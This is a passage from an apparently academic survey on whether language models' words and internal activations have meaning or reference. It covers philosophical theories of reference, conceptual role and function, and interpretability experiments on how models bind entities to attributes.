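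Green also thinks that Koch overlooks a more plausible condition, that the speaker must intend, explicitly or implicitly, to preserve reference. If a woman who had been talking about Obama insisted that she did not intend to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she was referring to him.

Green's own argument uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language and in keeping with its grammar. Green can perform a phatic act by saying "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it is Swahili for "The dog barks", as long as he is sensitive to its structure as a sentence with a noun and a verb. The words keep their usual meaning, and what he says can be true even though he doesn't understand it. Dust that settles into the shape of the same sentence contains no words, because grammar played no part in how it formed. Models are sensitive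 to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meanings. His argument also covers words such as "if" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming a thing.

Green presents this as a low bar, but Austin's definition requires uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and a sceptic could say that this already takes an intention. Green's test is sensitivity to grammar, which a sceptic may not accept as enough.

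Wheeler's criticism in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* is different. He argues that training uses internet posts as data about which words follow which, not as sentences that refer to anything. Somebody might similarly count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. He concludes that a model does not join the chains of reference that run through the posts. He relies partly on what ChatGPT told him about how it works, which is weak evidence, although the description of pretraining is broadly correct.

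Wheeler still thinks the outputs can be true or false, because developers designed the system to give true and relevant answers. He compares it with a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth because somebody designed it to. Similarly, when his bank's computer sends an automatic email to "Samuel", the name refers to him or to his son, who has the same name, even though no employee is thinking of either of them. On his view, a copy of ChatGPT assembled by accident, without any training on human writing, would produce no true statements.

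On Wheeler's account, ChatGPT treats a name more or less as a bundle of descriptions, which brings back the problem with description theories. If the model's only information about Peano were the sentence Luke read, the description would pick out Gödel, and the model's false sentence about Peano would be true. Wheeler could reply that real models have far more information. But people can refer to an obscure person even when they are wrong about them in most respects, and a model should be able to do the same.

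### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines bibliotechnism, its name for the view that models are cultural technologies, which pass on what people have written without having beliefs or intentions of their own. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does each printed copy of it. Even a copy made by accident, when a page falls out of the book into a faulty photocopier, still refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald call the copies' reference derivative because it depends on the biographer's.

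The photocopier example also helps answer Wheeler's criticism. A photocopier responds to ink and doesn't process sentences as sentences, but the words it copies still refer. So the fact that training a model consists of adjusting probabilities doesn't show that training breaks the connection between its words and what people wrote.

A photocopier only reproduces sentences, though, and a model writes new ones. Lederman and Mahowald work up to this through simpler systems:

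| System | Do its single words refer? | Do its new sentences mean anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | yes | it produces none |
| Program that copies random words from a corpus | yes | no |
| Program that chooses each word from the one before | yes | probably not, if they are long |
| Program that swaps the names in human sentences | yes | yes |
| Modern language model | yes | yes |

The random copier might happen to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but nothing about the corpus explains the order of the words. The name-swapping program might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program keeps the structure of a sentence that somebody wrote.

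Preserving grammar isn't enough in general to give a new sentence meaning, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a new sentence inherits its meaning if the system that produces it is sensitive to whether its training text was intelligible. Modern models appear to be, since they nearly always produce intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The proposal is plausible, but Lederman and Mahowald don't define intelligibility, and it's hard to explain what makes a sentence intelligible without mentioning that it has a meaning.

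Lederman and Mahowald see a bigger problem in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the training data almost certainly contains no such use for the model to copy. In a second proposed task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so the things named are also new. They ask what would follow if models have these abilities, which they did not test systematically.

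If these names refer, and do so only derivatively, some human intention has to be responsible. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rate responses during posttraining could supply it. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training would do well enough at the task for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- The developers could supply it, as the maker of a precise thermometer does when it shows a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred. This is also an objection to Wheeler.
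- The user could intend the name to refer to whoever the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would refer even if a random process had happened to produce the prompt.
- The reader could supply it, as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but readers can make equally good sense of a sentence that the wind has drawn in sand.

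The objection to relying on the user's intention is the least convincing. Lederman and Mahowald themselves hold that a random string of words isn't a meaningful sentence, so a random prompt wouldn't be a request for a new name. Many people will be unsure whether "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone in that case. When a real user asks for a name, the request plausibly helps to determine whom the name refers to. Koch also allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, and the words in that description could have borrowed their reference in the ordinary way. This works less well if a model starts using a new name that nobody asked for.

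Another response is to accept that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but deny that its invented names refer. Lederman and Mahowald explore a more radical response, interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The simplest explanation of the Robespierre case is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for him. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions.

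### Users of names who never meet the bearer

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that much of the debate has wrongly applied theories of how mental states get their content. He doubts that models meet the conditions these theories set. He thinks theories of language more directly address whether a model uses words meaningfully. In these theories, a speaker relies on a language that already exists.

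One such theory comes from Gareth Evans, who thought that a speaker's intention to preserve a name's reference, which Kripke relied on, was not enough to preserve it. His example was "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland. Europeans came to use it for the island by mistake, although they meant to use it as others did. Evans later proposed that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. People he called producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information or correct it. Consumers only get it from others, as all of us do with the names of the dead.

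Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. They have absorbed much of the relevant information, since they can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase or expand their answers. Even early models such as BERT and GPT-2 could tell, with some success, whether a name in a sentence belonged to a person, a place or an organisation. This view keeps part of the octopus argument, because a community of only consumers would have no naming practice to take part in. But Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which person they mean when two people share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation could settle it instead.

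His second theory is Ruth Millikan's. She explains the meaning of a word or grammatical form by its function, which is the effect that has led speakers and hearers to keep using it. The function of a declarative sentence is to produce a true belief in the hearer, and that of an imperative is to get the hearer to comply. A particular use can have this function even if it fails to have the effect, just as an order is still an order if nobody obeys it. It has the function because people's past success with the form helps explain why it occurs again. Such success doesn't explain the ants' trail, but Grindrod argues that it helps explain a model's output, because a model learns where words occur, and they occur where they do partly because of their functions. He admits that the model learns this through a massive analysis of past usage, which is quite unlike what a human speaker does.

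### What follows for the inside of a model

A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, although nothing inside the photocopier stands for him. Lederman and Mahowald say that words also refer when they come from a program that chooses each word by looking up the previous 999 in its corpus, since it would copy long passages. On their view, "clé" in a model's output could therefore refer to keys even if none of the model's activations did. Looking for an activation pattern that stands for keys wouldn't test this kind of externalism.

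Some versions require more. Green's requires sensitivity to grammar, and Grindrod's use of Evans requires stored information about the bearer of each name. If Mandelkern and Linzen's implicit intention is necessary, it too might be detectable in a model's activations. But a system could meet all these conditions without tracking where a particular key is.

The history of words also does little to settle what an instruction refers to. "Key" has a long history of use, but the user's message determines what "Box A" refers to, and the referent of "it" depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a model takes "it" to mean Box A and answers "rien", the French for "nothing". Externalists can explain why this is a wrong answer rather than a meaningless string, but not why the model chose the wrong box, because that depends on what it computed after reading the instruction.

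## The case that internal states have content of their own

Two theories of meaning apply directly to the internal states that a model computes while producing an answer. A state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states in the first theory, and from the job for which training selected it in the second. Neither theory requires the model to intend anything by its words.

### Meaning as a place in a network

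Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, say that Bender and Koller assume without argument that meaning depends on reference. They note that many meaningful expressions have no referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although presumably nobody has made one, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" although such a machine is impossible. People can also reason about things that don't exist, such as which part of the city a king of San Francisco would live in.

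Piantadosi and Hill's main example, "postage stamp", does have referents. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see or larger than a house. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents can't determine the concept. They think its role does. Roughly, people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. The concept therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

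Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill illustrate it with the equation $f = m \cdot a$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can't say what forces or masses are, but their thoughts about the equation still seem meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill count reference as one optional part of a concept's role. The word "water" already had a meaning before people discovered that water is H₂O and connected it with "hydrogen" and "oxygen". Similarly, the octopus lacks some parts of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but may have others.

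These examples show, as Frege argued, that an expression's meaning isn't simply its referent. They are weaker evidence that a system could have meaning without referring to anything. "Aphid-sized accordion" has no referent, but "aphid" and "accordion" do, and people understand the phrase by combining them. "Justice" is harder to explain this way.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn these roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. A learner can work backwards from the text to the concepts, just as someone could build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite a 1980 paper showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of just one. This makes it plausible that text preserves more about concepts than one would guess, but doesn't show that it preserves enough. They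 regard that as an empirical question that researchers can answer only by examining how a model's internal states relate to each other.

The simplest case is a symbol for "and". It has the right role if combining it with "true" and "true" gives "true", and combining it with any other pair of truth values gives "false". Any patterns of numbers that interact this way have the role, whatever they look like individually. In the box example, a state for "the key is in Box B" would have to combine with a state for "take the key out of Box B" to produce a state for "Box B is empty".

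### The inferentialist version

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply a related theory, the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism. In this theory, the meaning of a sentence depends on which inferences to and from it are correct by the norms of the people who use it. Someone who says the key is in Box B is committed to Box B not being empty, and others can hold them to this. Inferential roles therefore belong to a public practice, whereas Piantadosi and Hill are concerned with relations between internal states. Arai and Tsugawa see this as an advantage because they don't have to decide whether models have minds or intentions.

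They analyse models using Brandom's notions of inference, substitution and anaphora. Substitution concerns what happens to inferences when one expression replaces another, as when "the key" replaces "what is in Box B". In anaphora, a later expression depends on an earlier one, as "it" depends on "Box B".

Norms are harder to find in a model. A model may regularly go from "the key is in Box B" to "Box B is not empty", but that regularity doesn't make it a mistake to go to "Box B is empty" instead. Arai and Tsugawa appeal to the human feedback in posttraining and propose that truth for a model is a matter of consensus. The simplest version of that proposal fails when everyone shares a mistake. If everyone credited Peano with Gödel's theorem, the consensus would still be false.

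### Three objections to role theories

If a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all other concepts, a change anywhere in the network changes every meaning. This is the problem of holism. Two models trained on slightly different texts would have no meanings in common. Neither would two people with different beliefs, so those people could never disagree about the same thing. The usual reply is that roles only need to be similar, which fits Piantadosi and Hill's view that concepts become richer by degrees. But to compare the role of "key" in two networks, we need to know which state in the second network corresponds to "lock", and we would have to identify that state by its role too.

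It might be possible to match the whole networks at once. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers aligned word vectors from different languages and translated between them without knowing beforehand which words corresponded. The overall pattern of relations among the words was enough to match many of them.

A second objection is that roles don't determine truth conditions. Two people in separate rooms, each with a Box A and a Box B, could type the box instruction into identical copies of a model. In one room somebody carries out the move, but in the other somebody has secretly taken the key home. The two copies have the same internal relations, but "the key is in Box B" is true of the first room and false of the second. Nothing in those relations connects either copy to its own room. Twin Earth raises the same difficulty for "water".

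Piantadosi and Hill say that a person can determine what a word refers to by having the right relations between concepts. This works for "the thing you attach to a letter" if "letter" already refers to letters, but the network of concepts has to connect with the world somewhere. Role theorists often respond by adding a second factor, such as a causal history, to fix reference. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they don't claim that reference plays no role. Their theory would then mainly explain something like Frege's sense.

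The third objection is that a model learns statistical relations, which may not be inferential ones. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors tend to be close together, but "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold". This is a good objection to treating closeness as meaning, but a weaker one to a theory about how states affect each other. Arai and Tsugawa also point out that only older systems kept one fixed vector per word. Work by Merrill and colleagues in 2024 provides some evidence that models can learn which sentences entail which others from patterns of co-occurrence.

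### The vector grounding problem

The truth-condition objection has a well-known predecessor. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up a string of characters only leads them to more characters, never to the things the characters stand for.

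In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about the vectors in a language model. Patterns in language shape these vectors, so they aren't arbitrary, unlike the symbols in a traditional program, but this doesn't yet explain how a vector could be about keys. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states have meaning that is "intrinsic", or independent of anyone's interpretation. A positive answer wouldn't imply that the model understands anything or has a mind.

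Coelho Mollo and Millière think that researchers often confuse five kinds of grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of keys to |
|---|---|
| Referential | keys themselves |
| Sensorimotor | representations of how keys look and feel, and of turning them |
| Relational | other representations in the same system, such as those of locks and doors |
| Communicative | another speaker's use of "key", as the two work out a shared interpretation |
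| Epistemic | information about keys in a database or other store of knowledge |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it refers to, solves the grounding problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, and the second representation still needs a connection to the world. The main exceptions to this need are words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

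Harnad's own solution relied on sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière object by imagining a model trained on recordings of people's sensory and motor signals. It could connect the word "key" with the sight of a key and the movement of turning one. But like a language model, it would be learning from records of people's contact with the world, so sensorimotor grounding alone wouldn't make its states about keys.

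Relational and referential grounding may be less separate than the table suggests. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if models achieve referential grounding, it is because people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in the relations between words. On this account, training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on such traces but don't think they are enough.

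### How a state could get a function

*The Vector Grounding Problem* bases its account of referential grounding on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content in terms of function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, so their function is to pump blood, not to make noise. In the same way, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. The paper's final version (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

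Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can easily meet the first condition. People who had used keys wrote about them, so the text carries information about keys. This connects models to keys only indirectly, in the way most people are connected to enriched uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task in pretraining is to predict tokens, and whether a prediction is right depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call token prediction the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it fulfils by predicting tokens, and that some of these concern the world.

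Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward argument is based on posttraining. Developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how things are. If an internal state persists through this training because the information it carries helps the model answer correctly, it has the function of carrying that information. This holds even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, just as an animal's alarm state can represent predators even if the animal often flees from harmless noises. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that instruction tuning might have a similar effect, since following an instruction often requires keeping track of something beyond the text.

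They are more tentative about pretraining. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations. A model could memorise that "lock" is likely after many different strings, or it could develop a state that tracks where the key is and use that state for all those strings. The second option takes fewer parameters, so training should favour it. They find this most plausible in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where researchers have found states that track the board and affect a model's predictions. Ordinary text follows looser rules, and they expect pretraining to produce such functions only in limited areas.

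Examples in a prompt may also set a temporary standard of correctness. If a prompt pairs colour words with numerical colour codes, the model's next answer can be right or wrong about a colour. The model's weights don't change, so any function acquired this way lasts only while the model is processing that text.

None of this training involved the particular key mentioned in the box instruction. But a neuron can represent an edge that nobody has seen before, because evolution selected it for detecting edges in general. Training might similarly have selected a general mechanism for tracking where things are. The state that mechanism produced for this key would then get its content from the mechanism's function.

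On this account, putting a language model into a robot doesn't automatically give the model's internal states a new function. In SayCan, for example, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a separate controller carries out. Nobody retrains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new function. Newer systems are trained on images, language and actions together, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of their states may be selected for helping the robot succeed.

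### Whose success counts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts this kind of theory for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion. It holds that states in a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards what people believe. If all the raters wrongly think a certain bridge is in Paris, training will favour states that make the model output that claim.

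One reply is that raters' beliefs usually depend on the facts. Parents also correct children according to their own beliefs, and nobody concludes that a child's word "dog" is about the parents' opinions. But the child also meets dogs, and those encounters can correct both the child and the parents. The reply is more convincing where the reward doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, for example when a model writes a program and a computer checks whether it works.

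In a comment on a 2026 post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers to behave successfully. A controller that keeps an oven at 180 degrees has states that fit much the same description. Since Coelho Mollo and Millière separate content from understanding, they could accept that the controller represents temperature in a minimal way. Accepting this would make the claim about language models easier to defend but less impressive.

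### Why correlation cannot explain error

We can't simplify the account by dropping functions and saying that a state represents whatever it correlates with. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why, using an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog, so it is inaccurate when a horse causes it. But the state correlates with both. If it represented whatever it correlates with, it would mean "dog, or horse in poor light" and would be accurate when a horse caused it.

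This is called the disjunction problem. More generally, let $C$ be the set of all conditions that can cause a state $r$. If $r$ means "some condition in $C$ holds", then $r$ is true whenever it occurs, and the system can never misrepresent anything.

Treating a state's most common cause as its content doesn't solve the problem. If an animal's alarm state responds to a hundred harmless noises for every predator, its most common cause is a harmless noise. On the function theory, the state represents predators because detecting them kept the animal's ancestors alive.

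Correlation also fails to single out one cause in a chain. When someone writes about moving a key, the key's location affects what the writer believes, which affects the sentence and then the tokens. A state in the model could correlate with all of these. Considering the state's function is meant to settle which one it represents, but the dispute about raters' beliefs shows that people can disagree about what training selected for.

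### Three conditions for "the key is in Box B"

To apply the function theory, researchers check for the three parts of the philosophers' definition of representation, which are information, use and the possibility of error. For example, a researcher might suspect that an activation pattern $r$ represents the key as being in Box B.

The information condition requires $r$ to make that location more likely:

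$$P(\text{key in B} \mid r) > P(\text{key in B})$$

This should hold for different wordings and different numbers of moves. The researcher also needs texts that mention Box B last but leave the key in Box A. Otherwise, $r$ might encode only which box the text mentioned last.

Activation patching can test the use condition. If $r$ represents the key's location, replacing it with the pattern for Box A should change the model's answers to different questions as moving the key there would. The removal signal that Tang and colleagues found at the box number seems to fail this condition, because erasing it didn't bring the object back into the model's answer.

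The error condition is the hardest to test. The researcher could lengthen the series of moves until the model loses track of the key. If the text leaves the key in Box A, but $r$ occurs anyway and the model answers every question as if the key were in Box B, then $r$ looks like a false representation. If the model says "B" when $r$ is absent, the answer is wrong, but $r$ hasn't misrepresented anything.

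Even the first case shows a real error only if $r$ has the function of tracking the key. To find out, the researcher could examine copies of the model saved during training and see whether $r$ developed because tracking objects improved the model's predictions or answers. It is also unclear whether $r$ would be tracking the key's location according to the text or its actual location. If the user lies about having moved the key, $r$ may fit the text and still be wrong about the actual boxes.

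### What each theory predicts

If conceptual role theory is right about models, changing the state for the key's location from "Box A" to "Box B" should have many connected effects. The model's outputs should also imply that Box A is empty, that Box B is not, and that something in Box B can open a lock. The effects should be much the same if the text uses "transfer" instead of "move". Since roles come in degrees, a state that produces only some of these effects would have part of the meaning. The role could be spread over many activations, so failing to find one clear pattern wouldn't be strong evidence against the theory.

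Inferentialism makes fewer predictions about activations. On this view, meaning depends on which inferences the model makes, accepts and corrects in conversation, and its internal states matter only because they explain how it does so.

The function theory predicts that a model has states or mechanisms with the specific job of tracking objects. Damaging them should make the model worse at questions about where things are but leave, say, its French vocabulary largely intact. They should develop when tracking objects starts to reduce the model's errors in training. And if posttraining selects for accuracy, it should give states that carry information about what is true more influence over the model's answers.

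The two theories can disagree about the same result. Suppose a state's only effect is to make the model print "B" after "The key is in Box". The state would have very little conceptual role, but it could still have a function if training had selected it for carrying information about the key's location.

They also differ on a version of Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a duplicate of a person. Suppose an accident produced a copy of a trained model with all the same weights. Its states would have the same relations to each other, so conceptual role theory would give them the same meanings, at least as far as internal relations determine meaning. On the function theory, they would have no content at first, because nothing had selected them. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, such a duplicate could acquire content later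 by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Until then, every probe and patch would give the same result on the copy as on the original, so no experiment on activations could decide whether the copy's states had content.

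## How a model pairs each entity with its properties

The box instruction opens with "Box A holds the key. Box B is empty." Swapping the two letters keeps the same words but describes a different situation. To answer correctly, a model has to pair each box with its description. Psychologists call this the binding problem. It also comes up in vision, where a person looking at a green square and a blue circle has to keep each colour with its shape. The pairing has to be in the activations that the model computes as it processes the text, because no training text mentioned this particular key and so the weights store no knowledge of where it is.

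The model might have an internal stand-in for each box, to which it attaches whatever the text says about that box, or it might only associate words with each other, such as "A" with "key". The difference matters for theories of content because a state that represents the key as being in Box B needs some part that stands for Box B and not for Box A. Either method would produce the right answer to most simple questions, so researchers alter the activations to find out which one the model uses.

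### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts about where people live. One sentence might say that Alice lives in the capital city of France, and the next that Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. The people are the entities and the countries are their attributes. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok".

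Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The model assigns tag 0 to the first pair and tag 1 to the second, whoever and whatever they contain.
2. The activation at "Alice" carries both Alice and tag 0.
3. The activation at "France" carries both France and tag 0.
4. When a question mentions Alice, the model looks for the attribute that has the same tag as she does.

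Let $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ be the activation of entity $e$ with tag $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ the activation of attribute $a$ with tag $k$. The example contains $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},0)$, $\Gamma_A(\text{France},0)$, $\Gamma_E(\text{Bob},1)$ and $\Gamma_A(\text{Thailand},1)$. On this account, only their shared tag links Alice to France. The activation at "France" contains nothing about Alice that affects the answer, whereas a direct association would store something about Alice there.

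This leads to two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorisability and position independence. Factorisability means that researchers can replace one item in a pair without changing the rest. Suppose another text begins with the statement that Carol lives in the capital of Japan. The activation at "Japan" should be $\Gamma_A(\text{Japan},0)$, which doesn't depend on Carol. If a researcher copies this activation over the one at "France", the model should output that Alice lives in Tokyo.

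In LLaMA-30B, these swaps had the predicted effect. The new country became the likely answer for the original person, and the other pair stayed as it was. When the researchers replaced both the person and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person. When asked about the original person, it spread its probability almost evenly over the countries' capitals. The researchers held the later activations fixed during the swaps so that the model couldn't rebuild the pairs from the altered text.

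Position independence means that the model doesn't match people with countries by the positions of their tokens. In these models, researchers can change the position signal that attention uses without changing the activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of "Alice" and "Bob" this way. If position had determined the pairs, the answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about. They treat this as a general bias and correct for it when measuring accuracy.

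### Swapping the tags

An activation could combine an item with its tag simply by adding two vectors:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ gives the vector for the person or country, and $b$ gives the vector for the tag. Researchers can't observe $b$ directly, but they can estimate the difference between two tags. For the countries, this difference is

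$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from 500 samples by subtracting the average activation of countries in the first pair from that of countries in the second. The countries vary from text to text, so their individual features should average out, leaving the tags.

In the example, the activation at "France" is $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$. Adding $\Delta_A$ turns it into $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$, which has Bob's tag. Subtracting $\Delta_A$ from the activation at "Thailand" gives that country Alice's tag. The text still puts Alice in France, but the model should now answer "Bangkok" for her. Swapping the people's tags instead should have the same effect, and swapping both sets should restore the original pairs.

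| Tags swapped | Predicted answer for Alice | Predicted answer for Bob | Original answer still given, first person | Original answer still given, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Paris | Bangkok | 99% | 100% |
| countries | Bangkok | Paris | 0% | 3% |
| people | Bangkok | Paris | 0% | 1% |
| both | Paris | Bangkok | 97% | 99% |

The percentages come from many texts of this form. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A fixed association between "Alice" and "France" can't explain this pattern, because swapping the people's tags undoes the effect of swapping the countries' tags.

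The tags also work outside the texts they come from. In a test with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences estimated from the same task or from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags and 87% with tags from texts that list all the people before all the countries. It was 80% with tags from texts about who likes which food, and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, close to the 33% expected by chance. So the tags have little to do with countries or where people live. These replacements also worked better in larger models of both the LLaMA and the Pythia families.

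If the model treats Alice as living in Thailand after a swap, the change should affect more than one answer. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by adding facts, for example that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asking which colour one of the people likes. The model has to get from the person to the country, to its capital, and then to the colour. LLaMA-65B gave the original answer 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Swapping either set of tags alone reduced this to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both brought it back to 71% and 77%. Conceptual role theory predicts such connected effects, though two steps of inference are only a small part of what people do with the belief that someone lives in Thailand.

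### When models use associations instead

Feng and Steinhardt found that a model didn't use tags for multiple-choice questions, where it had to pair a label such as "A" with an option such as "Positive". They compared two texts in which the labels of "Positive" and "Negative" were reversed. Copying the activations at the end of each option from one text to the other switched the answer, even though those tokens were the same in both texts. The activations must therefore have contained the label itself, a direct association rather than a tag. They used the instruction-tuned Tulu-13B for this experiment because LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task.

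Training data may determine which method a model develops. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on an abstract pattern task. The network sees an example of three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and has to complete a new sequence with the same pattern. The researchers changed the activation at the third token as if the token had played the other role, A instead of B or the reverse, and measured how often the network then followed the opposite pattern.

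The change worked 98% of the time when any token could play either role in training, but almost never when each token always had the same role. Both kinds of network still scored near the maximum on ordinary test questions, since memorising each token's role was enough. With only 100 different tokens and two patterns, networks again scored well on these questions, but the change worked only 5% of the time. Adding eight more patterns raised this to 95%.

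Li and Webb report that the diversity of the training data also affected whether binding IDs developed in a task with entities and attributes. Even networks without attention showed signs of binding IDs. If large models develop in the same way, they acquire binding IDs because simpler associations stop working on varied text. That would help the function theory of content explain why training selected a state. Real training text is very varied, but the small networks' tasks were far simpler than ordinary language, so large models may develop differently.

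### What the tags record

In Feng and Steinhardt's texts, the first person always goes with the first tag, so the tag might record only the order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a record of this order. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The text ends with "Box Z contains the", and the model should continue with "coffee".

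The researchers collected the activations at the box's letter in the final prompt and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction arranged the boxes by order of mention. When the researchers moved the activation for Box Z one step along that direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". Two steps produced "map", and six produced "meat", the contents of the last box. Three steps produced "map" again instead of the next item, "coat". The researchers explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next place or skip it.

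Order of mention is different from position in the text. Dai and colleagues put filler such as "There is no particular reason" before the descriptions, which moved the boxes later in the text without changing their order. The value along the direction was closely related to the order and almost unrelated to the length of the filler. This helps explain why Feng and Steinhardt's results didn't depend on position. An activation at "Bob" can record that Bob came second even after researchers change the accompanying position signal.

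But an entity's position along the order direction depends little on whether the coffee is in the box. Dai and colleagues rewrote the descriptions so that the coffee and Box Z were "scattered around", with neither inside the other. The order of the objects still matched the order of the boxes along this direction almost as closely as before. Matching tags are therefore not enough to represent that the coffee is in Box Z, and something else has to represent the relation between them. The study used only artificial sentences, and it examined the prompt at the end of the text, so it doesn't explain how the model computes the order.

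A follow-up, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), used texts that give each person several attributes. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations for the places formed a rough grid. One direction separated them by person and the other by relation, so "Berlin" was in the cell for the second person and second relation.

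The researchers asked indirect questions of the form "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which require the model to infer the relation from the example. Changing the relation number at "Perm" lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation. Disrupting the grid made the models much less accurate, while similar changes in random directions had little or no effect.

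The researchers compare this grid with discourse representation theory, in which linguists introduce a variable for each entity in a text and list the statements made about it. For a text about furniture, they might introduce $x$ and state that $x$ is a table and was made in Australia. Such a variable is close to the stand-in for an entity that word associations lack. The theory names each relation, but the grid only numbers them, so the same cell could stand for where Jose lives in one text and where a brush was designed in another.

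This limits what the tags can contribute to reference. An order tag distinguishes the first entity from the second, but it is the same whether the first entity is Box A, Alice or somebody who never existed. It matches an entity with its properties within one context, without identifying that entity outside it. Bender and Koller's octopus could tag "rope" and "coconut" correctly in every message without any contact with ropes or coconuts.

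Under the function theory, a tag could still help represent a particular box if the mechanism that assigns tags has the function of tracking objects. But the experiments fit equally well with a mechanism whose function is to track mentions in a text. Anything that connects a tag to an actual box must come from elsewhere, such as the history of the word, the user's situation or the way training selected the mechanism.

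### Finding an answer in a longer text

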